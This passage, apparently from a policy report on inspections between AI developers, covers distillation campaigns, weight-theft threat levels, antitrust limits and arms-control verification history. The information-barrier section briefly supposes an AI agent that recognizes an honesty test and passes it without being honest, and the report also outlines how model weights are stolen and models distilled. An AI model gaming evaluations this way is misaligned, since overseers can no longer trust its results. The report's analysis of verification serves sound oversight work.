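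The amended version focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and wanted what Li knew about it. Lin dismissed this version too in June, and barred xAI from filing the claim again. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). She noted that employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and that a different ruling could expose any employer that does so to liability. OpenAI called the suit baseless and said it had never employed Li or acquired xAI's secrets.

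A developer that agreed to an inspection would have one legal advantage over xAI. The rival would have asked for the information and acknowledged in writing that it was confidential, so it could hardly deny knowing that. But the developer would still have to prove misuse. If the rival's next model used a similar technique, the rival's engineers could say they had developed it independently, which the law allows.

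The inspecting company also takes a legal risk. If its engineers have seen a competitor's method, anything similar they build later may bring a lawsuit, even if they invented it independently. A cautious legal department might therefore refuse an offer to inspect. An AI inspector whose memory is erased afterwards would help both companies, since the inspecting company could show that nothing from the inspection had reached its engineers.

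None of these cases involved copied weights. One of the best-known leaks of weights began with permitted access. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about two weeks a copy was circulating publicly. Meta had vetted each recipient, but once one copy leaked, nobody could recall it.

### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer sends many inputs to a strong model (the teacher), stores the answers and trains a weaker model (the student) to produce similar ones. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's answers and use the grades as rewards. Neither method requires secret documents. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and the dispute is over rivals who distill those models without permission.

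Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported further campaigns by seven labs based in China. Alibaba's campaign, the largest Anthropic had measured, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

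| Company accused | Reported | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | Over 151 million (May to July) | Reasoning, software engineering |

Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), which also names Xiaomi among the seven labs. *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the September findings, puts the total at nearly 200 million exchanges over five campaigns, so Alibaba's campaign accounts for about three quarters of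 the exchanges.

Other American developers have made similar complaints. OpenAI has warned of hostile distillation since early 2025 and attributed some of it to DeepSeek, and Google published its own tracker of the practice in 2026. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI supported the accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models copied. They judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

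The accusers have their own interests. Anthropic supports limits on chip exports to China and argues in its February post that the campaigns strengthen the case for those limits. It traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence supports the attribution, but only Anthropic and its partners hold most of it. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much the student models improved. The agencies go further and call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also describe DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million as misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek took.

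Trade secret law is a poor fit for this kind of copying because the developer sells the answers to anyone who pays. Anthropic based its February complaint on breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Holding fraudulent accounts plainly breaks the rules, but a rival invited to test a model would have legitimate access to the same answers, and only the terms of the invitation would limit how it used them.

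### Why black-box testing is sensitive

A thorough test can require as many queries as a distillation campaign. If a tester sees no dishonest answers in n independent trials, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials, and ruling out 1 in 50,000 takes about 150,000, which is as many exchanges as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. At the peak rate of Alibaba's campaign, that many exchanges would take just over an hour.

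Letting a rival ask about delivery dates and contract terms but not about programming helps less than it seems to. Anthropic reports from its own experiments that a student model can gain general reasoning ability, and with it skills in areas that the copied exchanges hardly cover. It also found that distillation could produce significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It gives no minimum, so developers have no published figure to use as a safe limit.

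The evidence an inspector would most like to see is also the most valuable to copy. A modern model usually writes out its reasoning before answering, and an inspector looking for an intention to cheat would start there. Anthropic normally shows customers only a summary of this reasoning. The aim of Alibaba's campaign was to get the full version and turn it into training data for its Qwen models. If PhosAgro's developer asked to read the complete reasoning of Pharcos's agent, it would be asking for the same kind of material.

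Defenses against copying can distort a legitimate inspection. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, to make the answers less useful for training. An inspector who sends thousands of similar prompts looks much like a distiller. If the developer's filters alter the answers, the inspector will draw conclusions from answers that real customers don't get. To prevent this, the two sides would have to exempt the inspector's account, which would remove the protection from an account that a rival can use.

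Some people already abuse access meant for testers. Anthropic lists security research programs, educational accounts and start-up accounts as the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It has tightened its checks on all three, so genuine outside researchers now face more scrutiny too.

The risk is much smaller when one agent questions another before a single deal. Three hundred questions could rule out a dishonesty rate above 1%, and they would teach a rival's model very little. But a rival could pose as many buyers. Five hundred deals with 300 questions each would again yield 150,000 exchanges, and the seller might never link them to the same rival. Limiting the number of questions per buyer would not prevent this unless the seller knew who was behind each agent.

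A company that queries a rival's model can also expose its own customers' information to that rival. Anthropic found that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot had fed their users' conversations into Claude to collect its responses, and that some of these conversations contained names, email addresses and company data. A tester that used its customers' real negotiations as test cases would likewise disclose those customers' information to the developer it was testing.

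### Training data and copyright

Disclosing training data also exposes a developer to legal claims from the people who own the material. Outsiders have difficulty proving that a model learned from a particular book. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a model can memorize a text without reproducing it, and that querying the model cannot reveal whether anyone consented. If the developer publishes a list of its sources, that list may give an owner the missing proof.

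In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle Bartz v. Anthropic, a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The authors' lawyers called it the largest publicly reported copyright recovery in history. The judge had earlier ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, which needs no license, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Liability therefore depended on where the files came from, which an inspector with access to the data and its records could discover.

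Shen and colleagues separate documents that describe a dataset from access to the data itself. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish high-level summaries, and the European Union's AI Act requires something similar. Neither obliges a company to open its datasets to the public. Access to the data can be costly or conflict with a developer's business interests, and Shen and colleagues divide it into three forms:

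- An outsider can ask whether a particular document is in the dataset and get a yes or no.
- An outsider can see samples or selected parts.
- An outsider can see everything used in one or more stages of training or testing.

A yes-or-no answer would tell a competitor very little. PhosAgro could ask whether the other side's model had trained on PhosAgro's leaked price lists, and would learn nothing about the rest of the data. But the same answer could be enough for a copyright owner to sue the developer, even if the arrangement hides from rivals how the model was trained.

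Confidentiality agreements do not remove this exposure, because a court can still order an inspector to produce notes. A company worried about what is in its data may therefore prefer that outsiders write nothing down. Most agents checking each other before a sale would have no reason to ask about training data, so this obstacle mainly affects inspections of one developer by another.

As for deployment details, developers also keep these back because someone who knows a system's internals can manipulate it more easily.

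### Antitrust and the safety talks

Even two developers willing to share everything might hesitate for legal reasons. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging sensitive information with a competitor can be evidence of such an agreement, and in some circumstances can itself be unlawful. If one developer learned during an inspection that its rival's next model was a year away, it could delay its own model or keep its prices up without fear of losing customers, who would be worse off as a result.

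In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) listed antitrust among the obstacles to cooperation between AI developers. They suggested having independent auditors examine the restricted information and report only whether a company's claims are true, which avoids several of the concerns because competitors never see each other's material. They also thought common industry standards would be safer if governments required them or companies developed them openly.

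The issue reached court in September 2026. On September 12 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for restraint in developing the most advanced systems. He wrote that government mediation would help and that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said his company did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. On September 15 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks.

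Four consumers filed Buist v. Anthropic in the Northern District of California on September 18. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs want a jury trial, an injunction and triple damages. They rely on press reports and executives' public statements, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses, and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The case had not gone beyond the complaint when Stan wrote, two days after the filing.

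The complaint cites the discussion of a waiver as evidence against the companies. It points out that no waiver exists, Congress has passed no exemption and no agency ordered the conduct. It treats Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and their decision to proceed as evidence of intent. If a court accepted this reasoning, a company could harm itself by publicly asking whether a safety arrangement was legal.

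Lehane, by contrast, says in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) that OpenAI sees no need for a waiver to coordinate on safety, and cites the airline industry as a precedent. The comparison works well for an exchange of accident reports but much less well for a joint decision to slow product development, which is what the consumers allege.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. By mid-September it had become part of an annual defense bill, but Claims Journal considered any AI proposal unlikely to pass before the end of 2026. The exemption might cover a test of whether a rival's model escapes its operators' control, but it would be much harder to apply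 to a test of whether a sales agent tells the truth about stock.

Buist affects one of the main reasons rivals would inspect each other, though the case is not about inspection. If two developers promise to limit a line of research and then check each other's compliance, the inspection records would document the kind of agreement that the consumers call illegal. A buyer and a seller such as PhosAgro and Pharcos do not normally compete, so their agents could examine each other with less antitrust risk. The risk would return if the inspection required the developers of their models to exchange technical details.

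### Undetected theft and convenient secrecy

Court records contain only the thefts that somebody noticed, could prove and chose to pursue. Ding uploaded files for about eleven months in a scheme the judge considered feeble. A more careful thief might never end up in court, especially a spy with a state's help. Companies may also decide not to sue, because a trial can embarrass them and force them to explain in detail what made the information valuable. The number of cases is therefore only a minimum for the number of thefts, and a poor guide to the true total.

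The records are equally poor evidence of how often companies exaggerate. Someone who claims a trade secret in court has to prove it, but a company can turn away an inspector by citing trade secrets without proving anything. Prosecutors alleged that Ding stole over 100 documents containing proprietary technology, and his lawyers contested the case before a jury, arguing that being a bad employee is no crime, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*.

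Critics think some of this secrecy mainly protects companies from scrutiny. Avin and colleagues observe that a developer has reason to hide incidents involving its own systems because they damage its reputation, especially if it doubts that competitors will report theirs. An incident report can embarrass a company without containing anything a rival could copy. Avin and colleagues also note that academics and journalists had uncovered much of what was then known about AI's harms, despite limited access and often despite resistance from developers.

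Shen and colleagues add that even compulsory disclosures are hard to check without access to the underlying data. A developer can publish a vague or inaccurate summary, and outsiders may learn of the problem only if a worker, supplier or customer complains. They cite an argument from earlier research that such transparency can serve large technology companies by giving the appearance of change.

A developer's motive for refusing inspection is easier to judge from which offers it refuses. Fear of copying is a good reason to keep a competitor's engineers away from the weights, but a weaker reason to refuse a neutral examiner who sells no competing model, works on the developer's own machines and takes away only an agreed answer. A developer that still refuses might be worried about leaks, lawsuits or what the examiner would find, and an outsider cannot tell which.

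## Threat assessments and treaty inspections

A government might block a developer from admitting a rival's inspectors, because governments increasingly treat the most capable AI models as security assets. Governments also have decades of experience deciding how much of a weapons program to show an enemy, which is the longest record of inspection between parties who fear each other.

### Why governments worry about stolen weights

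Discussions of this subject still use the vocabulary of *Securing AI Model Weights*, a threat assessment by the American research institute RAND (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts for it, including 14 from leading AI companies and six government security specialists. The report focuses on weights because a thief who has them avoids nearly all the expense of building a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen copy, the thief would need only the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights, and computing that costs less than half a cent per thousand word fragments.

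*Picking AI's Brain*, a summary of RAND's assessment by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine groups. Some are ordinary hacking, such as running unauthorized code or using stolen passwords. Others, such as bribing an employee or walking into the building, need no hacking. RAND also defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should usually stop. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the assessment, describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations.

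| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hackers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, places leading AI companies at roughly level 3, though this is a broad judgment about several companies at once. A company at that level cannot count on stopping a foreign intelligence service even when the attackers are outside the building, and an inspection would admit a team from a foreign rival that may be backed by such a service.

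Level 5 is still mostly a plan, though *SL5 Standard for AI Security* offers a first version of the requirements. Discussing an earlier generation of models, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that only level 5 would give real assurance, but that no company should adopt it alone while less careful competitors move ahead. If the leading developers agreed to adopt it together, each would want to check that the others had done so, which would require studying the defenses that keep it out of their systems.

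RAND observes that few people who work with model weights need to copy them. This favors inspection because a developer can limit most of these people to de facto white-box access. The weights file is also very large, which makes a bulk transfer easier to notice.

Training methods are much harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's levels to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. It reports that from 2012 to 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. Those methods exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. The experts consulted for the paper thought that even weak attackers could readily exploit careless talk and other human failings. Its main remedy is to reduce the number of people who know the whole of any method, and each inspector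 would increase that number. At the top two levels a company might also need shielded rooms, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel, some of which would require the state's help.

### Export law and military customers

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of the most advanced AI models. The rule covered unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the department would normally have refused a license to send their weights to China. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. That left no license requirement specifically for weights, although general restrictions on helping certain foreign military and intelligence users still applied. China has restricted exports of some recommendation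 algorithms since 2020.

An export control on model weights could apply to an inspection even if nothing leaves the building. Under US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export even within the United States. Unless the rule exempted such releases, a Chinese engineer who examined controlled weights on the developer's computer would need a license. An AI inspector has no citizenship, so regulators would have to decide whether the export happens when the AI reads the weights or when its owner receives the report.

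Commercial models also have military users. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades developers on safety, and its reviewers flagged the industry's turn to military work as an emerging source of harm.

National-security concerns affect even the inspection of an ordinary trading agent. Suppose the model that negotiates for a fertilizer company has the same weights as one that helps an army plan operations. An inspector who finds an input that makes the trading agent misbehave may also have found a way to attack the military system. The fertilizer company might not mind, but the model's developer and its government would.

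### What an inspector could learn from a data center

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement between the United States and China to declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation. To check a declaration, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what the training job involves. The same answers could reveal how quickly a country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading company organizes its training.

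Even one number a month reveals something about how a site is used. For example, a hypothetical site with 100,000 chips can supply 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If it reports 36 million, half its capacity sat idle, perhaps because it lacks power or cooling. If the figure doubles the next month, a rival may guess that a major training run has begun. Daley adds that analysts can combine such reports with satellite images and data on hiring and electricity use, and can keep them until better AI is available to interpret them. The inspected state therefore has to consider what future AI might infer from the data it reports now.

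This risk arises when states or developers check each other's promises about training, not when two agents check each other before a sale.

### Iraq's palaces and Britain's empty cupboard

Coe and Vaynman tested their model, with its floor and ceiling on monitoring, against three periods of rivalry, including the dispute over Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq could have escaped sanctions, and eventually an invasion, by proving that it had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It had suspended its programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors.

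Coe and Vaynman attribute this to the places the inspectors needed to search. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programs also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

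Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign of hidden weapons. They were wrong, but they had reason to be suspicious, because Iraq had concealed most of its biological program for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected. An AI developer's refusal is likewise weak evidence of guilt, especially if the inspectors want to visit places where it keeps other secrets.

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not depend on inspections. They limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships, and the signatories checked on each other through spies and press reports. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so they could monitor construction without entering shipyards. Land and air forces were harder to limit. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and only inspectors could have detected the change.

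Britain resisted such inspections because it was weaker than it looked. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only while other countries did not know. A minister called the shortage the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had discovered it, the French might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend them against Germany. AI companies could have the same motive, since a developer whose next model is disappointing, or whose security is poor, may fear inspection more than one with an impressive secret.

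### Missiles from silos to factory gates

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because it would have required inspections that the Soviets refused. In 1972 they signed SALT I, which limited long-range missiles without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better spy satellites.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute the same change to military missiles and space rockets becoming easier to tell apart, and they think improved satellites contributed little. In the early 1960s both countries launched the two from similar pads, so a satellite photograph could not show which was which. By the end of the decade the missiles were going into hardened silos while the space rockets stayed at well-known launch sites. Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that relied on these visible differences.

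Vaynman co-wrote both papers, and their explanations could both be partly right, but they have different policy implications for AI. If satellites mattered more, verification needs better sensors, whereas if the silos did, developers could help by running military systems at separate sites with a recognizable layout.

In talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union rejected one inspection plan and later accepted another. The missiles moved on mobile launchers, so satellites could lose track of them. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized that they could not accept such inspections either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen American stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

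In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed much narrower access, limited to a single production site. A sensor there would detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles made there. Both sides understood that this could miss some violations. Soviet leaders also came to see inspections as less dangerous, because they concluded that their military wanted secrecy mainly to hide waste and incompetence, which inspectors might expose without weakening the country.

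Under the INF Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*). Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock also checks only what comes out. This is simpler for missiles because a banned missile has a known size and shape, whereas a dishonest sentence can look exactly like an honest one.

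### Three inspections or seven

Early in 1963 the same two governments were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

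Daley points out that neither number came from a technical calculation. Suppose the instruments left 70 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random. Seven visits would give them a 10% chance of reaching one illegal explosion, and three visits about 4%. In practice they would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but no calculation could determine how large a chance was enough. Each government was deciding how much doubt and how many foreign inspectors it could tolerate.

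Companies would face the same choice. Three hundred test questions can rule out a dishonesty rate above 1%, but whether 1% is low enough depends on what the deal is worth and what the two firms think of each other.

### Who does the inspecting

Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database of 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The database comes from the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research center at Uppsala University in Sweden. Their analysis, which came out of a two-day workshop in April 2026, divides the mechanisms by who inspects: the parties themselves, a new organization that the treaty creates, or an existing organization that the parties delegate the work to.

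In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other in 95% of cases, and an organization inspects them in 4.9%. In treaties among many states, organizations provide the inspectors in 47.4% of cases. These percentages are consistent with 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones, which would account for all 99 mechanisms. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the difference to practicality, because two states can inspect each other but a hundred states cannot all do so. They also say that violators find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

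When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections, they normally sent their own people rather than using a go-between. This gives some historical support to direct inspection between two AI powers, or even two companies. However, each superpower could threaten retaliation and use its intelligence service to check what the inspectors reported, while two firms making a single deal can do neither.

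Rival states also promised not to obstruct the surveillance that made some inspections unnecessary. Ten clauses in the database protect satellites and other national means of surveillance from interference, and seven forbid concealment, all in bilateral treaties. Organizations use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues take this use of remote monitoring as a model for AI, with continuous monitoring of computing power and visits to investigate anomalies.

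They also warn that states tend not to formally demand a surprise inspection when the suspect has a powerful protector. They would therefore let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically. This would spare a small state from having to accuse a large one, but the parties would have to agree beforehand on what counts as unusual.

### A green light or a red one

The INF sensor answered one narrow question about a missile. Scientists have tried to do the same for nuclear warheads, where the difficulty is greater. To confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead, an inspector can measure the radiation coming out of it. But a full measurement also reveals what the warhead is made of and something about its design, which its owner will not show to anyone. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement and displays only the answer. One common design works as follows:

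1. The two sides agree on what counts as a warhead, for example more than a certain mass of weapons-grade plutonium.
2. A detector inside a shielded box measures the radiation.
3. A simple computer in the same box compares the measurement with the agreed values.
4. A green or red light comes on, and the box deletes the measurement.

The owner has to trust that the box does not secretly store or transmit what it measured, and the inspector has to trust that it does not show green no matter what it measures. If the owner builds several identical boxes, the inspector can choose one at random for the measurement and take another apart. The inspector must not take away the box that measured the warhead, because it might still hold traces of the data.

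No arms treaty has yet used such a barrier to confirm warheads. Inspectors under the US–Russian New START treaty instead counted warheads under covers that hid their shape. The technique has been developed mainly in laboratories and exercises. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on it from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built and tested a barrier together.

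Information barriers, designed for warhead inspections, measure a classified object but show inspectors only whether it passed. An AI inspector that its owner erases after it answers one agreed question would serve the same purpose when inspecting another AI system. The hard part would be defining the question. Physicists can state how much plutonium makes a warhead, and they can test the device on objects whose contents they know. Nobody has a comparable threshold for honesty, and an agent that has learned to recognize the test could pass it without being honest. The barrier would also hide the evidence of that mistake, since the other side would see only the result.

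### Why AI falls in the "dead zone"

Vaynman and Volpe use two properties to explain which technologies states have managed to control. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one, and inspectors have to look more closely when it is low. Integration is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. A close look at a highly integrated technology exposes many other secrets. The two properties roughly determine Coe and Vaynman's floor and ceiling.

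The study coded every technology that met its definition of a weapon or weapon platform. It covered 24 technologies but 29 episodes, because some technologies changed over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognize | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles after 1970. States reached agreements with few obstacles. | 16 episodes, including warships and aircraft. States often relied on spying or restricted inspections. |
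| Military use is hard to recognize | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements allowed intrusive inspections. | 5 episodes, including drones and cyber weapons. Almost every attempt failed. |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone". The only agreement in this group, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspection system. They expect AI to fall into the group too, because military AI will look like civilian AI from the outside and both will be used throughout the economy. They conclude that limits on military AI face insurmountable obstacles, and suggest regulating what states do with AI instead, even though other states could then respond only after the damage is done.

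Commercial secrecy need not prevent inspections. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. West Germany still came to accept inspections, which exposed little beyond the nuclear industry and made an attack less likely by reassuring Moscow that the country was not building a bomb. During negotiations for the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets, but states still agreed to an inspection system.

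These examples offer some hope for a narrow check on AI, such as whether a sales agent misstates its stock. But the nuclear industry was physically separate from most other industries, whereas a developer may use one set of weights in thousands of products. Andersson Sundén and colleagues make a related point about chemical weapons. Sarin has no civilian use, so an inspector who finds it has found a violation, while the chips that train a medical model can also train a cyberweapon.

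They identify two further differences, in pay and in the pace of technical change. Inspectors at international agencies earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, so an inspectorate would struggle to keep its best people. Those who left would take what they had seen to a new employer. The chemical convention's protocols from 1997 still largely work, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

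### Daley's three warnings

Daley's first warning, which draws on Coe and Vaynman, concerns the transparency-security trade-off. He asks for "filterability", meaning that the inspected side should be able to verify what a monitor collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on a promise to ignore everything else. He admits that nobody knows whether monitoring of large computing sites could meet this standard against a determined state.

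He also warns that better monitoring can mean better spying. AI that detects a forbidden training run from electricity data can infer other things from the same data. Better inspection tools could therefore make the inspected side less willing to share anything.

The third concerns politics. Opponents of the test ban argued that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but how well it worked depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents chose the assumptions most favorable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the treaty. Daley expects the same argument about AI, since somebody can always describe a hidden or divided training run that monitors would miss.

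He thinks the three problems make one another worse. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, restricted access leaves more doubt, and domestic opponents use the doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. The INF talks show that negotiators can sometimes reverse this. They dropped the demand to inspect everywhere, accepted that they would miss some violations, and reached a deal. But the treaty covered missiles that stayed much the same for years.

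A limit on computing power would not stay meaningful for as long. If methods kept improving at the rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about one eighth as many in two years. A developer could then stay below the threshold and still build the kind of model it was meant to cover. Daley accepts this and regards large training runs as a useful warning sign for the near term. He also expects a state to refuse even a system of mutual warnings if it believes a lead in AI would last and prove decisive.

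Scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley wants joint tests for AI too, in much shorter cycles and before governments harden their positions. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) similarly argues from nuclear history that negotiators should avoid planning for the worst case and that technical work should start even when a political opening seems unlikely.

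### How much a visible data center settles

Other researchers are more hopeful. *Verification for International AI Governance (2025)* concludes that states could probably verify many AI agreements without speculative technology. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of advanced AI in ways independent auditors can check.

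The main physical fact in favor of verification is that a large training run needs power, cooling and thousands of advanced chips, which few companies make. Like a battleship under construction, such a site would be hard for a state to hide, so rivals could count large sites without entering them.

A battleship's appearance showed what it was for, but a data center looks the same from outside whether it is training a weapon, serving a chatbot or standing half idle. Nuclear plants are a closer comparison. An American official wrote in 1967 that others could often find a nuclear facility without its owner's help, but "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection". Seeing data centers from outside helps most in verifying an agreement on how much computing power a state may have. It helps less in verifying an agreement on what the state trains, and hardly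 at all in judging whether an AI agent negotiates honestly.

Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work together on verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on November 24, 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues examine how to turn general goals for governing AI into specific claims that the other side can check. They describe three complementary approaches, which rely on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that both governments and industry would have to help find acceptable arrangements. The paper shows that experts from rival countries can agree on what to study, but it does not commit either government to admit inspectors.

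Official talks between the US and China have so far aimed at easier measures than inspection. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to continue discussing AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. By November, a formal dialogue and an emergency channel were moving forward, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). A state can report an incident without giving outsiders access to its buildings or models, so an alert system avoids most of the leaks that an inspection would cause. However, it depends on the state with the problem choosing to report it.

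### What a few dozen treaties can prove

The three periods Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how large the arms races were, but it doesn't increase the number of cases that test the theory. Coe and Vaynman chose the periods for their variety and used archives to judge whether officials thought a given inspection too revealing. They already knew whether the officials had signed, which could have influenced their judgment. The two INF rounds are the most persuasive case because much stayed the same while the inspection plan changed, although the Soviet leadership had also changed.

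Vaynman and Volpe include every weapon technology that fits their rules, which avoids selective choice of cases but leaves only five episodes in the dead zone. Even if all five had failed and were independent tests, a true success rate as high as 45% would be compatible with that result at the usual 95% level. Their rules also exclude technologies that only improve other weapons, such as microprocessors and communications. Much military AI would also be excluded for this reason, so their forecast for AI extends the theory beyond the cases used to test it.

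The Alva Myrdal Centre's database covers only treaties that states concluded, so it can show who inspects once rivals have agreed, but not whether a particular arrangement made agreement more likely. Several of its 99 mechanisms may also come from a single treaty, which would make the comparison between bilateral and multilateral treaties less reliable than it appears from the percentages.

None of these records covers a case where an owner could copy or alter the inspected party in a few seconds, or where anyone could erase the inspector's memory of what it saw.

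## What AI companies have let rivals and outsiders see

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's AI models in the summer of 2025, and in 2026 they discussed a contract for further tests. In both cases, the access was little more than a paying customer gets. Outsiders who sell no competing model have seen much more, including internal documents and, since October 2026, work inside the companies.

### Two rivals test each other

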